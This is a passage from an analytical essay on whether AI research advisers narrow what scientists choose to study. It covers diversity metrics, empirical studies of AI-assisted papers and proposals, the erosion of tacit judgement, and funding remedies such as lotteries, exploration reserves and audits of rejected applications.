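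Competition for credit gives laboratories a reason to choose different approaches. In the earlier case where one laboratory is enough, suppose the laboratories that took a successful approach share the credit equally. If all ten take the 30% approach, each expects 3% of the credit, but one that moved alone to the 10% approach would expect 10%. No laboratory gains by switching once three are on each of the two best approaches, two are on the third and one is on each of the others.

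Language models may be bad at recommending such a split. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Ballestero and colleagues had models play coordination games and found that they kept choosing alike even when the payoffs rewarded choosing differently, whereas human players spread out.

Raghavan now thinks critics exaggerate the danger of shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common complaint that sharing algorithms shuts more people out of jobs, since the number of jobs stays the same. They call lost exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. In one of their models, people choose one after another between two options of unknown quality, and each takes the option with the better average so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may stop trying it and never learn that it is better. Dividing people into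 groups that see only their own results gives the better option several independent starts. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the data that identifies the better option.

Hedden and Raghavan also give reasons why a shared algorithm might do less harm in practice. A few people who ignore its recommendations may explore enough for everybody. In their hiring simulations, an algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose better people than the firms did separately, because every decision then used all the information. But someone must first collect those estimates, and there are none to collect if an adviser has replaced everyone's own judgement. They say their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer separate algorithms wherever any number of people can pick the same option, as the ten laboratories can.

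### Three ways to measure variety

Checking for homogenization requires reducing a set of papers, proposals or videos to a number. Two common measures start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. These numbers give each text a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

The first measure is a proposal's average distance from recently funded work. If x is the new proposal and y₁ to yₘ are last year's awards, it is

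D(x) = (1/m) × [d(x, y₁) + … + d(x, yₘ)]

where d is usually the cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. This measures how conventional a proposal is, which differs from how much proposals resemble each other. If every applicant jumped to the same unheard-of subject, D would rise while variety collapsed.

The second is the spread of a whole set. One version finds the centre c of the set by averaging all the embeddings p₁ to pₙ, then takes the distance from the centre to the farthest text:

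spread = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

A single outlying paper can determine this measure of spread. If 999 of 1,000 papers converged on one subject and the most distant one stayed where it was, the spread would hardly change. The average distance between all pairs of texts is less sensitive to one outlier. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) uses this average to compare the keywords in language models' answers about climate solutions.

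The third measure is the effective number of topics, which needs a list of topics and the share pᵢ of work on each:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number = exp(H)

H is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly work is spread. Taking exp(H) converts it into the number of equally popular topics that would have the same entropy. If the logarithms are to base 2, the formula is 2^H instead. Applied to the ten laboratories, it gives these values:

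| Laboratories on each of the five approaches | Effective number | Chance of a solution if one laboratory is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5.0 | 68% |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.4 | 68% |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 30% |

The effective number falls by a third between the first and third rows, but this does no harm because every approach still has a laboratory. Harm occurs when an approach loses its last one. A checker should therefore report which topics have disappeared as well as the overall number. Peter and colleagues do something like this by sorting keywords into 48 climate topics and tracking which topics appear more or less often in models' output after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

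The result also depends on the size of the sample and on how the topics are divided. A sample of ten papers can't have an effective number of topics above ten, so comparisons need samples of equal size. If all cancer research counts as one topic, a shift from prevention to drugs won't show up in the result.

### Papers that use AI tools

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, January 2026) is the largest study of variety in science. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

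Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times the citations. AI users who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years earlier than non-users who did. The gains in output and citations persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

The study compared variety by repeatedly drawing 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and measuring the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also had lower entropy, meaning they were less evenly spread across the range they covered. This is useful support because entropy doesn't depend on one distant paper.

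The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, though people sometimes read it as the amount by which AI has shrunk science. If scientists write AI papers in addition to the papers they would have written anyway, the literature covers as wide a range of subjects as before. It narrows only if AI papers replace work on other subjects. That is plausible, since scientists have limited time and the rewards for using AI are large, but the comparison doesn't measure it.

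The study is also mostly about tools for doing research. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are widely used on images. A biologist who uses one of these to classify cells has usually chosen her question already, though the tool's need for data may have influenced that choice. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with abundant data and had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. This resembles the streetlight effect, and it could happen without anyone asking an AI system what to work on.

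Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as many people working around a popular result without building on one another's work. However, an AI paper and the papers that cite it together cover 3.46% more ground than the equivalent group for a non-AI paper, so individual AI papers don't seem to lead to narrower work.

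Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Fields with good data may attract both AI users and crowds.

### Proposals written with language models

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines research closer to the point when scientists choose what to work on. It covers the abstracts of about 57,000 awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of American science outside medicine, and 74,000 from the NIH. It also covers about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large universities, including ones that were not funded.

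They estimated how much of each abstract came from a language model by looking at its vocabulary. They took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had an OpenAI model rewrite them, which gave one pattern of word use for people (P) and another for the machine (Q). A later abstract is then a mixture,

(1 − α)P + αQ

and α is the share of machine-modified sentences that best fits its words. From 2023 on, α rose sharply. Abstracts fell into two groups, one near zero and one around 10–15%.

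Qian and colleagues measured each abstract's distinctiveness as its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked it among abstracts from its own year. Awards with a high α (the 75th percentile) ranked about 5 percentile points lower than those with a low α (the 25th percentile) at NSF, and about 4 points lower at NIH. The confidential proposals showed the same tendency.

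Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's proposals only with her other proposals, and found that those with more machine-written text were closer to recent awards. This comparison addresses the possibility that cautious scientists like both safe projects and writing with language models. It doesn't rule out that an investigator uses a language model mainly when her project is routine.

Another explanation is that the software makes everyone's prose sound alike. To test this, the researchers measured the 2021 abstracts' average distance from earlier awards before and after the rewriting, which changed the language but kept the science. The distance barely changed, so the measure seems to respond to subject matter more than style.

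The finding depends somewhat on how they detect machine text. When they used Google's Gemini to rewrite the abstracts, the link between α and distance was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the Gemini model, which came out later, is a poor match for what applicants used in 2023.

At the NIH, going from low to high α was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more publications in the first year or two, though the extra papers weren't among the most cited. At the NSF, α had no detectable link with either funding or publications.

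If the software causes the NIH result, applicants face much the same choice as the firms in the hiring model, because each gains by using it while the agency may receive a less varied set of proposals. But Qian and colleagues measured distance from past awards, not from other current proposals, and they describe all their results as correlations. Machine text in an abstract also doesn't show that a machine suggested the project, since many applicants may have chosen their own project and asked only for help with the wording.

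### Investors, writers and coding agents

Venture capital offers better evidence about tools that help people choose, because investors use such tools to decide which young companies to back. Bonelli's *Data-driven Investors* found that firms adopting technologies such as machine learning shifted towards startups whose businesses resembled ones that investors had already tried. They became better at avoiding failures among those startups but less likely to back rare major successes. Bocconi University gives a stock market listing and a highly cited patent as examples of such success. It explains that the models learn from past companies and so may judge unusual ones badly. Bonelli also used differences in automated screening that plausibly arose for reasons unrelated to the investors' own strategies, so a causal explanation is more credible here than in the studies of papers and proposals.

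The same tools might widen a search in another way. ECGI's *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data Driven Venture Capitalists* describes how they let investors follow thousands of startups through signals like hiring and website traffic instead of waiting for introductions. That could lead investors to founders they don't know who run the kinds of business they already know. A research funder could similarly get more first-time applicants but fewer unusual topics, so it should measure the variety of applicants and topics separately.

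Several studies cited by Peter and colleagues, including Padmakumar and He (2024), also found that language models made their users' work more alike. But writing experiments are weak evidence about research agendas if everyone receives the same essay question, because the subject is then fixed before anyone uses the writing assistant. They are more relevant to what happens after a laboratory has chosen its project.

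AI doesn't always reduce variety even at that later stage. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. OpenAI's Codex produced about 18 estimates per run, close to the 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams, while Anthropic's Claude Code produced about 53. No statistical model from either agent exactly matched one from the human teams, and Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents' methods were at least as varied as people's.

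The agents still had some narrow habits. Codex used the same basic kind of regression in 95% of its runs and never used a common alternative that Claude Code tried in 70% of its runs. The agents also did not choose the question, so their varied methods do not contradict the repeated topics in Fujimura's runs. A laboratory could use agents to try many methods on its problem and still be working on the same problem as everyone else.

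### Separating AI's effect from fashion and incentives

Research agendas also converge for reasons unrelated to AI. If a government announces a large fund for battery research, many laboratories will move into batteries whether or not an AI system recommends it. A fall in variety after laboratories start using these systems is therefore weak evidence that the systems caused it.

The simplest improvement is to compare the change with the change among similar people who had no adviser:

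effect = (change in variety with the adviser) − (change in variety without it)

Suppose the effective number of topics falls from 20 to 15 in fields that adopted an adviser and from 20 to 17 in comparable fields that didn't. The adviser's estimated effect is (−5) − (−3) = −2, a loss of two topics, and fashion and other shared pressures account for the other three. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the adviser, which is doubtful if the fields that adopted one were already the most crowded.

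A funder could avoid that doubt by assigning advisers at random to whole groups of laboratories. Variety is a property of a group, so ten laboratories that share an adviser provide only one measurement of it. With ten laboratories per group, the funder would need about 16 groups, or 160 laboratories, in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between them. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more groups.

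Comparing three kinds of group would be more informative than comparing two: groups with no adviser, groups whose laboratories share one, and groups in which each laboratory has a different one. If variety fell only with a shared adviser, sharing would be the problem. If it fell as much with different advisers, the advisers probably all favour the same subjects. This is plausible because Peter and colleagues cite research showing that models from different developers increasingly give similar answers. However, changing the model did change the questions in Fujimura's runs.

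Random assignment also keeps incentives from distorting the comparison, because the groups in each condition face the same rewards on average. The funder would have to vary the incentives too to find out whether they make an adviser's effect worse. For example, it could tell half of the groups in each condition that it will pay for only one project on any topic.

None of the studies of papers, proposals or investors has this design. Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments, in which some people gain or lose access to a shared algorithm for reasons unrelated to their work. A platform would create such an experiment if it gave a new adviser to one country's creators six months before another's, provided someone recorded what both groups were making beforehand.

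A funder that can't run an experiment can ask applicants to write down their ideas before they consult an adviser, and keep a record of the adviser's suggestions. If the first ideas vary but the final proposals converge on those suggestions, the advice is a more likely cause than fashion, which would have affected the first ideas too.

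## Keeping judgement that the numbers do not record

Asking applicants to write down their own ideas before they consult an adviser helps only if they can still think of good ones. Many defenders of human judgement fear that AI advisers will erode this ability, but they often merge three claims: that nobody can write taste down, that no machine can learn it from data, and that people lose it when they stop using it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, but they can still ride after years without practice.

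### How Polanyi thought scientists choose problems

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case that science depends on tacit knowledge. In his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, he worked out that cyclists stay upright by turning towards the side they are falling to, and turning more sharply the slower they are going. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and hearing it doesn't teach anyone to ride. He also described a machine for blowing light bulbs that a Hungarian factory had imported. It failed for a year to make a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

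Polanyi thought that research skills are just as hard to pass on in writing. An apprentice learns them by working beside a master and picks up rules that the master may never have noticed.

Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) argues that a scientist, having limited time and ability, should pick a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for her. An easy problem wastes some of her ability, and one that is far too hard wastes all of it. The right problem is usually the one that excites her most. It therefore differs from person to person, so an adviser that gives every laboratory the same ranking can't find it.

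A scientist judges how deep and important a problem is mainly by her field's standards, which Polanyi sorts into plausibility, scientific value and originality. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the interest of the subject itself. Polanyi suggests that physics has dull objects but is accurate and has broad theories, while biology is weaker in both respects but studies living things, which are more interesting. The standards of plausibility and scientific value encourage scientists to conform, while the standard of originality rewards dissent.

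Polanyi also believed that these standards are uniform across science, because each scientist can judge the fields next to her own, and these overlaps connect distant fields such as astronomy and medicine. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of about 0.2 between grant reviewers' scores for the same proposal. But he was writing mostly about finished contributions, which are easier to judge than plans.

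### Whether taste can be written down or learned from data

Polanyi's own list of standards counts against the claim that taste cannot be written down at all. A laboratory could give the list to a new student or an AI adviser, and it partly overlaps with the seven scores that Fujimura's agent gave its questions. But the list doesn't explain how to weigh a very original idea against a slightly implausible one, or how to recognise either.

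Polanyi gives an example of judgement without a stated reason. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show that a hydrogen atom hitting a metal wire transfers up to a hundred electron volts of energy to it. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. They seem to have missed nothing by ignoring it. But this is one case picked in hindsight, and physicists who were wrongly ignoring a real discovery might have reacted the same way. Polanyi accepts that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, and regards this as a drawback that comes with keeping out cranks.

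A machine may be able to learn taste even if nobody can write it down. Language models, like apprentices, can learn from examples without being told the rules. Models have already learned to predict both citations and one researcher's preferences well above chance, though they predict the preferences less well.

Records leave out much of what an apprentice learns from, such as the ideas her supervisor drops after ten minutes and the worry about a particular instrument that made him drop them. Records also go out of date because, as Polanyi points out, a scientist's own work may force her field to change its standards. So the claim that taste can't be learned from data is fair for the data most advisers have now, but too strong in general. A laboratory could narrow the gap by recording its rejected ideas and, as far as people can state them, the reasons for rejecting them.

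### What a portable number leaves out

Records leave some things out by design. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that numbers suit large institutions because people who share little background can understand them and add them up. Porter describes information as "communication with people who are unknown to one another" (quoted in *The Limits of Data*, Issues in Science and Technology). To put a judgement in this form, people have to remove whatever a stranger would not understand.

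One of Porter's examples is the hide, an old English measure of land. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. A king who gave each of his soldiers a hide gave them about equal livelihoods, whereas giving them ten acres each could leave some with plenty and others hungry. But only people who knew the local soil, weather and game could say how big a hide was. Acres replaced hides because a distant official could check them.

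A citation count means roughly the same thing to every funder, but it leaves out what a problem would be worth to a particular laboratory, such as one with a half-finished instrument and only one student who knows how to use it. Better counting won't fix this, because a number that depended on such details would no longer be comparable between laboratories.

The loss does little harm while people remember it, but Nguyen is concerned about what happens when they forget. He calls it value capture when someone has rich or still-forming values, her surroundings offer a simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning without being adapted to her situation. His relative went on a long-planned European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners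 when they hadn't reached their daily step target.

Under Goodhart's law the person's goal stays the same, but in value capture it changes, so she may no longer notice that the measure is a poor guide. Nguyen thinks people at least as often keep the old goal in name only, which he calls application capture. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and wisdom, but judge her papers by their citation counts and then write more like the ones that scored well.

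Nguyen's main example is American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that schools used to pursue different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving poor communities nearby. After a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants came to assume they should attend the highest-ranked one that would take them. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most eventually abandoned that mission. The schools may have been responding to money, and some applicants to employers who read the same rankings. Nguyen's other example, the United Nations' Human Development Index, is harder to explain that way. Governments became intent on raising their scores although no money depended on them, and they ignored the long report that called the index a gross oversimplification.

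Nguyen thinks adopting a ready-made value isn't always wrong, because it saves effort, motivates people and makes their decisions easy to justify. But people who adopt one stop adjusting it to fit themselves. When he took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to move up the standard scale of difficulty. He began to enjoy himself when he looked for elegant climbs instead. A woodworker who let watch time define a good video would have no reason to find out whether a different aim for her channel suited her better.

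In Nguyen's terms, using a proxy under control means regularly checking whether it still serves the fuller value, and changing or dropping it if it doesn't. He bases his claim that people often fail to do this on observation and other scholars' fieldwork.

### Experiments on treating the measure as the goal

Accounting researchers have tested a similar idea on managers. Choi, Hecht and Tayler's *Lost in Translation* (2012) uses the term "surrogation" for managers acting as though a performance measure were the strategy it stands for. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of a car company that wants to innovate, measures innovation by counting the new features on each model, and ends up adding gadgets.

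In two experiments published in 2012, Choi and colleagues found that surrogation was most common when managers' pay depended on one measure of a goal, and less common when it depended on several. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) found that managers who helped to choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation. These results suggest showing users of an AI adviser several signals instead of one combined score, and having them decide what the adviser is meant to achieve. Both are easy to try, though the 2012 experiments were about pay and may not apply to an adviser that someone consults privately.

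People may give numbers too much weight even when their pay doesn't depend on them. In 2024, Linda Chang, Erika Kirgios and colleagues reported 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. Participants chose between two options, each better on one quality. Some saw the first quality as a number and the second in words or pictures, while others saw the reverse. Participants favoured whichever option was better on the quality shown as a number. An AI adviser creates the same imbalance when it shows a video's predicted view count beside a sentence about how useful the video might be.

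A small calculation shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose a project's value has two equally important parts, one measured (M) and one unmeasured (U). The parts are independent and follow standard normal distributions, so

V = (M + U) / √2

also has a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory head can perceive both parts perfectly but gives them weights a and b when she picks the top 10% of projects. Her picks then have these average values:

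| Weight on M : weight on U | Measured part | Unmeasured part | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| 2 : 1 | 1.57 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| 4 : 1 | 1.70 | 0.43 | 1.50 |
| 1 : 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.24 |

With weights of 4 to 1, the overall value falls by 14% and the unmeasured part falls by about two thirds, while the figures in her annual report improve.

### Whether unused judgement decays

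The evidence so far on whether people lose judgement they don't use is about carrying out tasks rather than choosing them. The best-known study is by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

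A drop of six percentage points in three months is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but something else may have changed at the same time. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the AI, the patients may have differed, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in total during the second period, which may have tired the doctors.

Experiments on learners can rule out such differences. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published a trial in which 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, used a programming library that was new to them. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster either. Those who asked it for explanations tended to do better in the quiz than those who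 had it write the code, but they had chosen to use it that way, so they may have been keener to learn.

The design of an AI tool can greatly affect how well people perform without it. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand Turkish school students who practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students given an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who never had one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely prevented the drop in exam scores.

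It isn't clear how far this applies to choosing what to work on. A doctor performs hundreds of examinations a year, and laboratory tests can confirm what she finds. The head of a research laboratory may choose two projects a year and wait five years to learn how they turned out. With less practice, she might have less skill to lose. The poor agreement between grant reviewers is also a reason to check that a skill exists before spending money to preserve it.

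Good choices about what to work on may depend on having done such work oneself. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask an expert or a machine. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, fear that researchers who delegate whole questions will lose their feel for how difficult or useful a question is. They also argue that someone who has never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent is doing one properly. If they are right, an AI that only carries out work could weaken people's judgement about what to work on, even if it gives no advice.

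Delegating execution could also improve taste. A scientist who can try ten ideas in the time that one used to take has ten results to learn from. Lotz and Wenzel hope that agents will free up time for judging which questions matter. No published study has measured how well people choose projects before and after they start relying on an adviser, so the claim that this reliance erodes taste is still a plausible guess.

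### What happened to Go players

The board game Go offers some evidence on the other side. Players choose among many options at every turn, and since 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, they have been able to consult programs that play better than any human. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 on more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They compared each move with the one a strong program would have played, and called a move novel if nobody had played it in that position in earlier games. After superhuman programs appeared, human decisions improved markedly, and novel moves became more common and more closely linked with good play.

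The professionals studied with the programs at home and then competed alone, whereas the Polish doctors had AI help during some of the examinations. That difference might explain why the professionals improved and the doctors seem to have got worse. It suggests using an AI adviser to criticise choices after people have made them.

A game of Go also has a clear winner, and Go programs are reliably right. An AI grant adviser that ranks 59% of random pairs the same way reviewers would is much worse to learn from, and someone who studied with it could pick up its mistakes.

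These results also cannot show whether players have come to play more alike, because they compare moves with past games rather than with other players' moves in the same year. Many professionals adopted an early corner invasion that programs favoured and human teachers had long discouraged, but this is anecdotal evidence about one opening.

### Tao's worry about flattened difficulty

If Polanyi was right that scientists should look for problems that are neither too hard nor too easy, they need a way to tell how hard a problem is. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argued that AI was taking this away. He wrote that AI tools had "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas of mathematics, and with it people's ability to locate promising new problems.

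Tao describes a shortage of good problems, which he admits sounds odd because anyone can invent as many problems as they like. He compares it to a country short of drinking water beside an ocean. Computing a very distant digit of pi, for example, is an open problem, but solving it would teach nobody anything. Good problems are just beyond what known methods can do, so solving one requires a new method. If a program solves both the easy and the fairly hard problems without showing how, mathematicians can't tell where known methods stop working. AI certainly still can't solve some problems, but Tao sees no clear boundary around them, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because companies don't publish their failures.

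He also expects people to become secretive about promising directions, because even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured.

A problem can lose its use as a guide even when the solution is correct. Tao's example is the Navier–Stokes regularity problem, still open when he wrote, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids such as water always have smooth solutions. The answer would change little for engineers and forecasters, who already simulate fluids well enough. Mathematicians value the problem mainly for the ideas they expect to find on the way. If AI solves it without producing such ideas, Tao thinks the field will have used up one of its best problems and lost the "new targets" that people usually find while working on it.

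*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration first signed by 25 Fields Medal winners, holds that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark. Sanderson (2026) writes in *If math is more than proof* that many mathematicians now say proofs were always a proxy for human understanding. He proposes that universities give similar credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations". That might reward the right thing, but committees would have to judge such explanations by taste or find another proxy.

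Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, is more hopeful. He expects AI to clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). On this view, a strong program's failure to solve a problem makes it easier to recognise as worth working on. Bloom and Tao could both be right if companies published their failed attempts. A list of the problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve in October, with a note on how far each attempt got, would help someone choose what to work on more than the total number tried would. Bloom's own list also required a lot of judgement before any program read it. Erdős stated some of his problems unclearly, and Bloom had to decide what the most sensible version of each one was.

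Neither Tao nor Bloom offers a measurement, and mathematics may be unusual, because no program can make a five-year field trial easy through reasoning alone. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects that identifying promising questions will remain essential work for people. The people who do that work will need to have practised it.

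### Ways to practise choosing

Chris Olah, an AI researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, has published exercises in research taste that don't require waiting for a project's outcome. In one, a researcher writes a list of ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses with the mentor the ratings that surprised her. This resembles the apprenticeship Polanyi described, but gives her more examples per hour. It trains her to predict her mentor, so it will also pass on the mentor's blind spots. Asking two mentors who disagree would reveal some of those blind spots.

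Someone who uses an AI adviser can write down her own ranking, with a reason for each of her top few choices, before she looks at the adviser's list. This makes her exercise her own judgement every time and gives her a record of where the two lists differ, so she can check later which did better in those cases. If her rankings drift towards the adviser's over several years, she may be learning from it, or she may have just adopted its metrics as her own standard. The reasons she wrote down could help her tell which.

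In an experiment reported in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues partly tested the effect of deciding first. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to swap to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some used designs that made them think before relying on the AI, including one that asked for their own decision before showing the AI's. As a group, these participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also liked the designs less, so people may skip the step if nobody requires it. The experiment measured reliance on the day, so it doesn't show whether people keep their judgement over years.

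No published trial seems to have tested whether Olah's exercises, or ranking projects before seeing an adviser's list, improve or preserve how well people choose projects. One reason may be that a trial would need so many choices. Suppose a laboratory head can pick the better of two projects 70% of the time, and that this falls to 60% after she has relied on an adviser for some years. She would need about 350 comparisons with known outcomes from before the fall, and another 350 from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 20 comparisons a year, each set would take her more than 17 years. A funder whose 30 programme officers each ranked 20 pairs a year could collect a set in about seven months. However, it could measure only the officers' average accuracy, and it would still have to wait for the projects to finish.

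## Reserving part of the agenda for other ways of choosing

A funder that waits for its projects to finish still learns only about the projects it chose. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model learns from. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model that never sees outcomes for some group can learn nothing about that group without further assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) also accounts for people's reactions to the policy. If researchers stop sending a foundation unusual proposals because its adviser rejects them, the foundation can't later reconsider the proposals it never received.

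One remedy is to choose a share of the work in some way that doesn't depend on the adviser's predictions.

### Exploring and exploiting

Exploiting means choosing whatever looks best on current evidence. Exploring means choosing something partly to find out how good it is.

Suppose a funder pays for 100 projects a year, and projects on familiar topics succeed 20% of the time. From a handful of old cases, its adviser estimates that new topics succeed 10% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. If the adviser always favors topics with the higher estimated success rate, it will recommend only familiar ones. About 20 projects a year will succeed, as it predicted, and no result will correct the 10% estimate.

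The simplest fix, known as epsilon-greedy, is to make a fixed share of the choices at random and follow the adviser for the rest. Suppose the funder awards 10 of its 100 grants each year by lot to projects on new topics. In the first year, there is a 62% chance that at least three of the ten succeed, which would beat the success rate of familiar topics. After five years and 50 projects, the chance of beating that rate is 92%. Moving all 100 grants to new topics would then bring ten more successes a year.

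If the adviser was right, the reserve means one fewer success a year. A funder that thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the adviser was wrong would expect to lose about four successes over the five years, and to need about five more years to make up the loss. It would also have to wait for the research to produce results. A woodworker who publishes weekly and reserves one video in ten would make only about five reserved videos a year, but she would know within days how each had done.

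*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) supports the general point in theory: an algorithm can learn the best policy if the existing policy is partly random and explores.

### Auditing what the machine rejected

A funder can find some of its adviser's mistakes without funding anything, by having people read a random sample of the rejected applications. Take a funder that rejects 350 applications by machine when 3% of them, or about ten, were worth funding. This is close to the loss in the earlier example of a triage that cut half the pile. If people read n of them, and we treat the draws as independent, the chance of finding at least one good application is

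1 − 0.97ⁿ

Reading 20 gives a 46% chance. Reaching 95% takes 99. (The true number is slightly lower, at 90 if exactly ten are good, because nobody reads the same application twice.)

An audit of 20 rejected applications that finds none worth funding is therefore only weak reassurance. Even if 14% of the rejected applications deserved funding, such an audit would find none about one time in twenty. These figures also assume that readers recognise every good application. If 3% deserved funding and readers spotted only half of those, the chance of finding at least one among 20 would fall to 26%, and the funder would need to read 199 to raise that chance to 95%.

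At three reviews each, 99 applications need 297 reviews, compared with 1,050 for the whole pile. A funder could spread the work by reading 20 applications a year for five years, as long as it doesn't change the tool during that time. For CRANE, an audit before the rejections went out would have taken less work than the full reassessment that Times Higher Education reported, and finding a single good application in the sample would have been a reason to stop.

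An audit can show that people disagree with the machine, but the funder has to pay for some of the projects to find out whether the people or the machine is right.

### Drawing lots among good applications

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which applications are good enough, and the funder then draws the winners at random from some or all of those. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council has done this since 2023 in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme, which funds the highest-rated proposals outright and can draw lots among the next tier.

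NERC (2025) compared the scheme with its predecessors. Men, white applicants and people who declared no disability had higher success rates under both systems. All three gaps were smaller with the lottery, but chance alone would produce that pattern one time in eight. Luck in the draws also made the gaps smaller. They were about 2 percentage points for sex, 9 for ethnicity and 7 for disability, whereas a more typical draw would have left about 4, 12 and 8. Even a draw among every fundable proposal would have done little to close the gaps, because a lottery can't correct bias in the scores that determine who enters it.

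If an AI screens applications before a lottery, the lottery can select only from those the AI accepted. A funder that wants to discover the AI's mistakes has to put some of the rejected applications into the draw.

The British Academy introduced a lottery for its Small Research Grants, partly to reduce the work of assessors, and has extended the trial. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and a random draw picks the winners from those that pass. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation ...*, found that applications rose after the change, most of all among Asian and British Asian applicants. Many more scholars from ethnic minorities also won grants, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). These results are encouraging about who applies and wins, but they don't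 show whether the research was better or more varied.

The UK Metascience Unit, a government unit that tests ways of funding research, ran simulations and trials of partial lotteries. In *A year in metascience* (2025), it judged the evidence insufficient to call them highly effective. Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, also objects to them in principle. He argues that if reviewers can rank one application above another, even by 0.2 of a mark, there is presumably some difference between them, and that if 0.2 of a mark doesn't matter, it is unclear why one mark or ten would.

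How much information a lottery discards depends on how noisy the scores are. If average scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 marks and a reliability of 0.44, like the ESRC's averages of four reviews, an application 0.2 marks ahead of another has a 56% chance of being the one that a very large group of reviewers would prefer. An application a full mark ahead has a 78% chance. Coe is right that a small lead carries some information, but drawing lots between applications 0.2 marks apart discards very little.

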